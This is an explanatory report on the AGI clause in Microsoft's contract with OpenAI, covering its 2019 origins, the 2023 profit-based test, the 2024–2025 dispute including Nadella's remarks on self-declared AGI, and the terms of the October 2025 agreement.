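# Microsoft's public position on the OpenAI AGI clause, and its interests in it

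## What Microsoft agreed to, 2019 to 2023

The AGI clause was a group of terms in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Under these terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's new technology if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined stage at which an AI system can do most work better than people can. The clause dates from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019. The two companies argued over it in 2024 and 2025, then agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They appear to have dropped the clause in April 2026.

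OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its first co-chairs were Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018. In 2016 Microsoft, led by Satya Nadella, began supplying OpenAI with cheap computing on its cloud platform, Azure. Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft over what he called a betrayal of the nonprofit's mission. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had filed his suit too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

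The 36-page agreement of 2019 became public as a trial exhibit in the lawsuit, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The evidence for the terms that the companies reportedly added in 2023 is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources and press accounts of investor documents.

### The investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, reports that Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion, and that in return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's nonprofit had just set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. A second deal, for up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021 but was not made public until January 2023, when Microsoft announced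 a third. Microsoft described the third investment only as "multibillion dollar", but Quartz, reporting from the trial, puts it at $10 billion and the total at more than $13 billion.

The cap on profits was generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining". California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Paternership With OpenAI* reports that the terms, set out in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, gave the company a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment. Until OpenAI met that target, it would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 percent a year, which alone would double it in about four years.

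However, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money from Azure rather than from the capped return, because OpenAI would have to buy so much computing. Microsoft therefore had three interests in the contract: a return on its investment, a large cloud customer, and the use of OpenAI's models in its own products. The AGI clause most directly affected the third.

Microsoft had no seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft's Role in OpenAI-Musk Showdown*, Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over the company. Yet an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire describes, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval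 required a majority of the investors, weighted by contribution, so Microsoft's 85 percent share amounted to a veto. GeekWire's list of these decisions does not include a declaration of AGI.

### "Pre-AGI technologies"

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal on 22 July 2019 in a joint press release (Microsoft, 2019). It described the partnership as a way to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence" and named Microsoft as OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing "new AI technologies", without mentioning any limit on which technologies those would be. In the release, Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history, while Nadella did not use the term and spoke of democratizing AI and keeping safety "front and center".

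The limit appeared in OpenAI's own post of the same day, which *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes. OpenAI wrote that it needed a great deal of capital for computing and did not want to change its focus by building a product. It intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The press release gave no sign that Microsoft's rights had a limit.

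OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2019 contract, in the passage that The Verge quotes, uses the same definition in the singular. The definition works as a description of an ambition but is awkward in a contract, because it does not specify how much work is "most", who measures performance, or whether a system has to do the work or only be able to. As Willison points out, an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

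The clause's stated purpose was to keep AGI under the nonprofit's control, so that no investor would own the technology OpenAI had been founded to build for everyone. In an August 2018 term sheet, before Microsoft signed, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play in a world after AGI. The term sheet, summarized in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), also stated that the nonprofit board's fiduciary duties ran only to the nonprofit and not to the investors. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* attributes the AGI limit to OpenAI's insistence. Altman gave Musk a similar account in private in 2022, saying that OpenAI had needed the capital while preserving a way to "give the AGI to humanity", although he was writing to an aggrieved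 former donor and had good reason to stress the mission.

### How the clause worked

The fullest descriptions of the clause's workings appeared in WIRED in 2025, before the 2019 contract became public. They cover three provisions.

OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI as the charter defines it. Microsoft had no vote, and its recourse if it disagreed was to go to court. The 2018 term sheet gives some idea of how exposed this left Microsoft. If the board's duties ran only to the nonprofit, a director had no obligation to consider how declaring AGI would harm Microsoft, and could well have felt obliged to declare it.

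The companies reportedly added a second test in 2023, "sufficient AGI", which was defined by a sum of money rather than the charter's vague wording. A system had to be capable of generating the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that these came to about $100 billion, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI had to show only that its technology could earn the money, not that it already had. For this test, according to WIRED, OpenAI's board would make the determination and Microsoft also had to agree, but could not unreasonably withhold its agreement. A court might have to settle any dispute.

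The $100 billion figure, which critics mocked, makes more sense as a measure of when investors could expect their full return than as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft's target stood at $92 billion in January 2023, close to the reported total for all the early investors. On this reading, the test protected Microsoft from losing the technology before OpenAI could pay what it owed. It did not guarantee payment, because the evidence of future profits would have been OpenAI's own forecast.

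The remaining provision barred Microsoft from building AGI itself. OpenAI indirectly confirmed this when it announced the revised agreement of October 2025, listing among the changes that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with others. The bar made the rest of the clause considerably more dangerous to Microsoft, which could build models of its own but not the kind of system it would need to replace what OpenAI withheld.

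### One test or two

WIRED's two accounts differ on how the tests fitted together. According to its news report, a declaration by the board under the charter definition was enough to cut Microsoft off from the new technology, and sufficient AGI was a separate test that required Microsoft's approval. In the other account, Steven Levy wrote that OpenAI had to meet both tests before it could withhold anything.

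If the board's declaration was enough on its own, Microsoft's access to its most important technology depended on how a few directors applied a definition with no agreed measure. OpenAI would then have had strong leverage in any negotiation, even if the board never made the declaration, and Microsoft would have had a direct commercial interest in how people understood the word "AGI". If OpenAI had to meet both tests, a premature declaration would have achieved little by itself, because Microsoft could have pointed to the missing profits and carried on. Microsoft's interest would then have been more in the financial evidence than in the definition of intelligence.

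The reporting on the investor documents favours Levy's version. As Willison quotes it, The Information reported that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems with the required earning power. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, summarizing the same report, describes the profit requirement as an addition to the charter's standard. Both descriptions suggest that the 2023 agreement made the AGI threshold harder to meet, rather than just adding another way to meet it. This would also fit Microsoft's bargaining position, since it was about to commit ten times what it had invested in 2019 and could ask for better protection. However, the companies fought hard over the clause in 2025, which is easier to understand if the board could trigger it alone. That dispute does not settle the matter, because even a remote risk to a very valuable right can be worth fighting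 over.

The Decoder also reports that a single unnamed source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it amounted to AGI. If that was right, neither test threatened Microsoft's access before then. The claim is hard to reconcile with either of WIRED's accounts.

### Why Microsoft signed

Microsoft paid for most of the effort to build a technology and agreed to go without it if the effort fully succeeded. Levy's explanation for this seemingly strange bargain is that Microsoft did not believe AGI would arrive before the contract ended in 2030. When he interviewed Nadella in May 2023, Nadella seemed untroubled by the prospect and said that with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, "all bets are off". This could be a serious point, since the terms of a software licence would be a minor concern for everyone if such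 a system existed. The answer was also convenient, because Nadella had just committed $10 billion and had little to gain from telling a journalist that the contract had a flaw.

Microsoft's internal emails give Levy's explanation some support. In January 2018 Nadella consulted his executives about OpenAI's discount on Azure. According to TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026), he wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead. He mentioned AGI only to relay Musk's view that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI research, replied that he had visited a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that run AI models. People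 who thought this way would not have worried much about losing the rights to AGI. But they wrote these emails eighteen months before the investment, and opinions at Microsoft had changed by the time it signed.

Competition with Google changed their minds. In June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after examining how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, was more promising than the alternatives. They wanted the deal to help Microsoft compete over the next few years, and for that they could tolerate a limit on some future technology.

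By 2022 the worry had grown. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* reports on an email from that April in which Nadella feared that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had built the personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to a small supplier, Microsoft, which ended up with the more valuable business. Musk's lawyers used the email to argue that Microsoft's motives had always been commercial. Nadella himself testified that the arrangement was commercial from the start.

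The email shows why Microsoft wanted access to OpenAI's models badly enough to accept unwelcome terms such as the AGI clause. But IBM's mistake was to depend on a supplier for the most important part, and the clause allowed OpenAI to stop supplying Microsoft. An executive with that comparison in mind had good reason to ask for the sufficient AGI test the following year, though no published evidence shows that Nadella made the connection.

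Nadella seems to have paid little attention to the nonprofit whose board held the power to declare AGI. The Next Web reports that, under cross-examination, he said he was not aware of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026 and could not name any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. Musk's side wanted the jury to conclude that the nonprofit was a shell. If Microsoft also saw it that way, it would have regarded the board's power over AGI as a formality.

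On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Nadella and Scott learned of it 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. Over the next few days, while Altman negotiated his return, Microsoft prepared a subsidiary to take in OpenAI's staff, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion. In text messages quoted by GeekWire, Altman suggested possible new directors to Nadella and Scott. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". None of the messages GeekWire quotes mentions AGI, and Nadella testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". But the new directors would inherit the power to declare AGI, and Microsoft was helping to choose them even though it had no formal say.

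## Nadella's objection to self-declared AGI, and the dispute of 2024 and 2025

### The first reports of strain

Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and the AGI clause did not change. OpenAI's board could still end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2024) described this power in a May newsletter, and by that autumn some people at OpenAI had found a use for it.

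The New York Times broke that story in October 2024, after interviewing 19 people familiar with the relationship. *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported that Nadella was at first willing to invest billions more in OpenAI, but reconsidered after the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion that year and wanted more computing power at a lower price, while Microsoft's executives worried that their AI work depended too much on OpenAI. In March 2024 Microsoft had paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, a competitor. Two people told the Times that Inflection's co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was leading an effort at Microsoft to replace OpenAI's services.

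Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* excerpts a Times report that some OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft supplied too little computing and would be to blame if a competitor built human-level AI first. The Times connected this to the clause, observing that building human-level AI could also get OpenAI out of the contract. Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI* quotes the Times as saying that OpenAI's executives see the clause as "a path to a better contract". The Times had this from one unnamed person familiar with the negotiations, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the bargaining that followed.

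On 6 December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering dropping the AGI clause. Today in the Markets' *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft* reproduces the report. OpenAI was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and needed billions in new investment. Microsoft had less reason to provide the money if it would lose the technology when OpenAI succeeded. That week Altman told a New York Times conference that OpenAI intended to treat AGI "as a mile marker along the way", whereas the contract treated it as the end of Microsoft's rights. Microsoft declined to comment.

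The two reports are compatible. OpenAI could see the clause as an obstacle to investment and, if Microsoft would pay to remove it, also as something to sell.

### What Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel

Nadella made his best-known remark about AGI in February 2025 on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives. Nadella was answering a question about Microsoft's revenue, though journalists later quoted the remark as a comment on OpenAI. In the episode, *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, Patel noted that Microsoft had reported $13 billion a year in AI revenue, which would grow tenfold in about four years at the current rate. He asked what Microsoft would do with so much machine intelligence, and whether it would need AGI to earn $130 billion. Neither man mentioned Microsoft's contract with OpenAI in the interview.

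Nadella replied that people should look for economic growth before discussing Microsoft's revenue. If AI was another Industrial Revolution, it ought to produce similar growth. His figures varied. He first said "10%, 7%", then 5 percent after inflation for the developed world, and a little later settled on 10 percent for the whole world. By comparison, he said, "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Benchmark hacking means tuning a system to score well on a test without making it better at what the test is meant to measure. By saying "us", Nadella included Microsoft in the criticism, at least nominally.

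Nadella also misstated the starting point. He said that developed countries were growing at about 2 percent, or roughly zero after inflation, but the usual 2 percent figure is already adjusted for inflation. His target for rich countries was therefore about two and a half times their normal growth, which is ambitious but much less dramatic than a rise from zero.

Patel calculated that the larger target, 10 percent growth in a $100 trillion world economy, would mean an extra $10 trillion of output every year. The world economy already grows by about 3 percent a year, so AI's share would be closer to $7 trillion. Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion if Nadella believed in growth on that scale. Nadella accepted the logic but answered that supply and demand must eventually match. He treated what customers paid to run AI models as a limit on how fast to build.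 He expected other companies to build too much, and said he was "thrilled" to be leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028, when prices would have fallen.

The growth test thus helped Nadella explain why Microsoft was not spending ten times as much, which mattered to its shareholders. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* pointed out another interest, which is that Azure's growth depends on many industries adopting AI, and this would also raise GDP. The test also suited Microsoft under the AGI clause, because OpenAI's board could not simply declare that the world economy had grown by 10 percent. It is unclear from the interview whether Nadella was thinking of the clause, and his answer makes sense without it.

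### Whether cognitive labour can run out

Near the end of the interview, Patel said he still could not tell whether Nadella thought AGI was "a thing". He asked whether there would be a system that automates all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer.

Nadella objected to the definition, arguing that cognitive labour is not a fixed quantity. An AI agent might sort his email, but he would then have a new task, such as reviewing the three most important drafts. Patel asked whether AI would ever do that second task too. Nadella conceded that it might, but said a third would then appear. Earlier tools also changed the nature of mental work without eliminating it.

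Patel answered that horses are still more useful than cars on some terrain, yet nobody employs millions of them. Nadella replied that this compared humans and machines along one narrow dimension. He said societies had prized what they now call cognitive labour for only about 200 years and could come to value other things people do.

Nadella may well be right about employment and status, but this is a weak answer to Patel's question. Earlier tools could not learn the new jobs they created. Spreadsheets made more work for analysts because they could not do the analysis. The "general" in AGI refers to the ability to take on unfamiliar tasks, and a system with that ability could learn new tasks about as quickly as people invented them. Nadella's argument holds only if people keep some lasting advantage in new work, and he gave no reason to expect that.

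The argument exposes a problem in the charter's definition of AGI, which the contract relied on. "Most economically valuable work" could mean the work that people did in 2019 or the work they do on the day of the declaration. On the second reading, the threshold keeps rising, because each time AI masters a class of tasks, the price of those tasks falls and a larger share of the remaining value lies in whatever people still do better. A court would have had to choose between the readings, and Microsoft would have preferred the second.

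### Growth as a test of AGI

Economic growth is a good measure of whether AI is useful. Statisticians outside the industry compile the figures, a laboratory cannot train a model to score well on them, and they reflect benefits to customers as well as sales by technology companies. But growth has serious defects as a measure of whether AGI exists.

The main problem with Nadella's growth benchmark is that it measures adoption as well as capability, and adoption is slow. In the same interview, he said companies would have to redesign their work around AI agents, as manufacturers once did around lean production, and he expected that to "take its time". He also thought nobody could deploy very powerful systems until the law had settled who was liable for them. By his account, a system could outperform people at most valuable work for years before the growth figures showed it.

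Growth also depends on more than AI, so a war or an energy shock could keep it below 10 percent even after AGI had arrived. Growth above 10 percent would not show whose system was responsible. If Google's models caused the boom, it is hard to see why Microsoft should lose its rights to OpenAI's models.

Patel raised a different difficulty. He said wages around the world total about $60 trillion a year, so AI could hardly add tens of trillions in value unless it automated or supplemented labour on an enormous scale, which would take something like AGI. The growth Nadella wanted to see would then be a late result of AGI, which he was reluctant to define. Nadella did not dispute this, and turned to how democracies could keep rewarding labour.

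These defects would have been decisive in a contract. Microsoft's rights were due to expire in 2030, and a clause triggered by 10 percent world economic growth would almost certainly not have taken effect before then, even if OpenAI had met the charter's definition years earlier. Microsoft would therefore have gained nearly as much from the growth test as from deleting the clause. However, Nadella offered the test as a way for the industry to judge itself, not as a contract term.

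Nadella's objection to self-declared milestones is much stronger than his substitute for them. OpenAI stood to gain a great deal from declaring AGI, and its own board decided whether AGI had been reached. According to Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI because of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is valuable, but it is far from most of the valuable work in an economy, so a declaration on that basis would have been very close to what Nadella had complained about.

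But Microsoft was no more neutral than OpenAI, since it stood to lose if anyone recognized AGI. The sensible remedy was to keep the definition of AGI and change who decided whether it had been met, which is roughly what the companies did in October 2025.

### The growth figures in late 2026

Nearly two years after the interview, growth is still far below Nadella's mark. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for the year (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). It forecast 2.1 percent for advanced economies, where Nadella had asked for 5 percent, and 2.3 percent for the United States (Hou, Yicai, 2026).

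One American figure looks closer, the annual growth rate of 4.3 percent from July to September reported in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But the rate was 2.2 percent in the quarter before, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, puts it at only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. Brown attributes the latest upward revision partly to investment in AI infrastructure. This investment is spending on the supply of AI, and Nadella had said that the evidence "can't just be supply-side".

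In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, tried to isolate AI's effect by running the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom in data centres. He found that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because American companies import most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6 percent. These are total increases after more than two years of building, so even the larger one adds less than 0.3 percentage points to growth each year. Lifting US growth from 2.3 percent to Nadella's 5 percent would take roughly ten times as much.

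Furman cautions that this is a single model, and he left out productivity gains, the effect Nadella cared about most. He thinks such gains are beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Other evidence also suggests that any gains are small. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure showing that US productivity grew by 0.07 percent in the year to March 2026. The measure excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

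AI itself improved greatly over the same period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small, and that most of the transition probably lies ahead. So while the low growth figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, they are a poor measure of how capable the systems are, which is what the AGI clause depended on.

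### Bargaining over the clause

While Nadella was talking about growth, the companies were negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, as Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) explained, and it had promised recent investors that it would do so. Landymore reported that OpenAI could lose $20 billion in funding if it failed. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on OpenAI by delaying its approval.

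On 16 June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed a "nuclear option" in which they would accuse Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, possibly ask federal regulators to review the contract, and campaign in public. Axios thought this could backfire by drawing regulators' attention to OpenAI too. The immediate quarrel was over Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was buying for $3 billion. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* notes that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property and sold a competing coding tool, GitHub Copilot, so OpenAI wanted to keep Microsoft from getting Windsurf's technology. According to The Decoder's account of the Journal's story, Microsoft wanted a guarantee that its access would continue even after AGI. The two companies gave the Journal a joint statement about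 their long-term partnership.

Two days later the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025), Microsoft was willing to do so because it could rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030.

Microsoft's fallback access lasted until 2030 only if OpenAI's board did not declare AGI first, which The Information described as the one risk in the arrangement. If Microsoft walked away and the board then declared AGI, Microsoft would be in court, perhaps for years, without OpenAI's newest models and still barred from building AGI itself. This explains why Microsoft cared so much about the clause, even though Nadella found its central concept so unsatisfactory.

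The Information's story, also from June, gave the fullest list of demands. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and extend its rights beyond 2030, and was withholding approval of the restructuring to secure these terms. OpenAI refused to give up the clause and wanted to reduce the 20 percent of its revenue that it paid to Microsoft. One possible compromise was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a later and even less definite threshold. The companies also disagreed about the size of Microsoft's stake. The Information reported that OpenAI had offered 33 percent if Microsoft gave up its claim on future profits, while the Journal reported that Microsoft might accept 35 percent.

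Six months earlier, OpenAI had been considering dropping the clause without any such pressure. It most likely changed its position because it had learned how much Microsoft would concede to have the clause removed. With so many other terms still under negotiation, it made no sense for OpenAI to give up the clause for nothing.

The Information wrote that in 2019 Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause, while the Journal's sources said that some had never wanted it and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable". The two accounts may describe different executives.

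By June 2025 Nadella's podcast remark had become part of the dispute. The Journal reported that it had stunned some officials at OpenAI, since Altman had once called Nadella an "AGI believer". The Information quoted it to show how much Nadella disagreed with Altman, who reportedly thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI. OpenAI's officials had practical reason for alarm, because Microsoft was unlikely to accept a declaration quietly when Nadella had publicly dismissed self-declared AGI. Some coverage overstated what Nadella had said. According to the headline on Landymore's article, Microsoft no longer believed OpenAI could achieve AGI, but Nadella had criticized the practice of declaring AGI and the way people defined it.

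OpenAI had also made it harder for itself to declare AGI. WIRED reported that June on an unreleased OpenAI paper that set out five levels of general AI capability. A graded scale suits gradual progress, but the clause required a single point at which AGI had arrived. Had OpenAI published the paper, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked which level counted as AGI and why OpenAI's own researchers had not identified it. They could also have quoted the paper if it placed current models near the bottom of the scale.

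Each company could therefore seriously harm the other, but neither could get what it wanted by doing so. A declaration of AGI would have led to a lawsuit, and Microsoft would probably never have consented to the restructuring. If Microsoft withheld consent for too long, it would deprive OpenAI of funding and hurt a company in which it had invested more than $13 billion and whose models its own products relied on. In September 2025 the companies announced a tentative deal in a non-binding memorandum, and on 28 October they signed the final agreement.

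## The October 2025 agreement

The agreement of 28 October 2025 let Microsoft keep using OpenAI's new models after AGI, and OpenAI could no longer decide alone that AGI had arrived. The companies have kept the contract private, so most of what outsiders know comes from a joint announcement on OpenAI's website. Microsoft filed the announcement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission the next day. The filing makes the announcement better evidence than the leaks of the previous summer, but the text is short and leaves several important terms undefined.

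### The terms on AGI

Under the agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement describes no way for the panel to act before OpenAI does, or for Microsoft or anyone else to ask it to. The panel could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was Microsoft's worry, but it could do nothing if OpenAI never declared it.

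Microsoft's rights to models and products were due to expire in 2030, according to a January statement by Microsoft (2025). The October agreement extended them through 2032 and to models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not explain what makes a guardrail appropriate or who decides, so OpenAI may have kept some room to hold back a model it considered dangerous. Even so, the extension of these rights was the most valuable change for Microsoft.

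Microsoft's rights to research IP would end sooner, lasting until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement defines research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and gives as an example models meant only for internal use or research. The definition excludes model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code for running and fine-tuning models, and anything related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these.

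The two lists overlap, because an internal research model also has weights. Lockwood, in online notes on the agreement, called the distinction unclear. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, took it to mean that Microsoft could not have the weights of research models at all. But the announcement gives Microsoft rights to research IP for a limited time, so the more natural reading is that Microsoft had access to those models and would lose it later.

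On that reading, Microsoft could lose access to the first AGI for a time, despite the promise of models after AGI. OpenAI might use that system internally before selling it. If the panel verified AGI at that stage, Microsoft's rights to research IP would end, and it would have to wait until OpenAI released the system, or a successor, as a product.

The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI, alone or with third parties. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, the resulting models were subject to compute thresholds, presumably a ceiling on the computing used to train them. The announcement describes the thresholds only as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

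That may have been less generous than it sounds. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, showed Patel a new data centre and said it had about ten times the training capacity OpenAI had used for GPT-5. He added that Microsoft had tried to increase capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. If "significantly larger" meant ten times, Microsoft could have reached the ceiling with that data centre. Because the thresholds covered only models built with OpenAI's IP, Microsoft had a reason to develop its largest models without it.

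### Gains and concessions

After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company. This stake was worth roughly $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft's share had been 32.5 percent before OpenAI's latest funding rounds diluted it. The restructuring also replaced Microsoft's capped claim on profits with ordinary equity, whose value has no cap.

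OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Customers had already committed to $392 billion of future purchases from Microsoft's commercial business (Microsoft, 2025), and OpenAI's order would raise that total by almost two thirds. Such a large order from one young company is also a risk. On the earnings call of 29 October, Mark Murphy of JP Morgan asked how Microsoft judged whether AI companies could honour contracts worth 20 times their current revenue. Hood answered that Microsoft installs the chips for a contract only when the contract is about to start, which leaves time to check on the customer.

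In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing. The analyst Zeus Kerravala, whom Nolan quotes, called the loss of cloud exclusivity a "major concession" but thought Microsoft had been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand anyway. The earnings call supports him, since Hood expected Microsoft to be short of capacity until at least the end of its financial year in June 2026. Microsoft therefore did not much want to use the right, and Nadella told Patel that it had made no sense to become "a hoster for one model company".

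Microsoft also lost its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could now release some models with downloadable weights, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and develop products with other companies. Joint products that used the API had to run on Azure, but other joint products could run on any cloud.

OpenAI accepted these terms under time pressure. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article from the week of the deal, reports that OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion in funding if it had not completed the conversion by New Year's Eve. Estimates from the summer were twice as high.

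### What Microsoft would still have lost

AGI still mattered to Microsoft after October 2025, but it now threatened Microsoft's income and exclusivity more than its access to models. The announcement did not say when the revenue share or exclusivity would end if AGI never came, but Nadella said on the earnings call that both would continue "until AGI or through 2030".

| Microsoft's interest | Without verified AGI | After verification |
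|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, with safety guardrails for later models |
| Exclusivity of those rights, and API exclusivity | Through 2030, according to Nadella | Ended |
| Research IP | Through 2030 | Ended |
| Revenue share | Through 2030, according to Nadella | Ended |
| Stake of about 27 percent | Kept | Kept |

The revenue share is the easiest of these losses to estimate. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* puts the share at 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, as earlier reports had. If the payments stopped, Microsoft would lose $20 of every $100 that OpenAI earned. But OpenAI would keep that $20, and Microsoft's 27 percent stake would entitle it to about $5.40 of the money, so its net loss would be about $15, before tax and any change in the value of the shares.

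Microsoft therefore still gained from a late finding of AGI, though less than before, while OpenAI gained from an early one. Microsoft's possible loss also shrank each year, because verification in 2029 would end rights that had little more than a year left.

### Nadella's forecast to analysts

On the earnings call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said Microsoft's shares were trailing the market despite excellent results. He thought investors feared a coming change, with "AGI" as shorthand for it, and noted that the term was still in the OpenAI agreement. He asked whether Nadella saw anything, AGI or otherwise, that might weaken Microsoft's position.

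Nadella said that the new agreement created "more certainty" about Microsoft's IP rights, even in relation to the definition of AGI. He spent most of his answer on "jagged" intelligence, where a model is superb at one task and poor at another. He expected this unevenness to last a long time, however fast models improved, and said that products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants would smooth it out for customers. He ended by saying that he did not expect AGI, "as defined, at least, by us in our contract", to arrive "anytime soon".

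Nadella's forecast that AGI was far off suited Microsoft very well. If he was right, the revenue share, exclusivity and research IP would all last until 2030, and customers would go on needing Copilot. He was also talking to shareholders who were nervous about the subject. But he had been sceptical about claims of AGI since at least February, and the forecast may well have been sincere. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a summary of an interview from the day of the deal, Nadella said that he and Altman agreed the term "AGI" had become "nonsensical" through constant redefinition.

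Nadella's argument from jaggedness is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people only at "most economically valuable work", not at every task. A system could fail badly at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. Nadella may have had a stricter definition in mind, since the only public wording dates from 2019 and it is unclear from the announcement whether the sufficient AGI test survived.

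### The November interview

Nadella recorded his second interview with Dwarkesh Patel within about a week of the earnings call. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, also interviewed him. Nadella spoke as though Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models was secure, saying that Microsoft would have them "for seven more years" and would use them "to the maximum" in its products.

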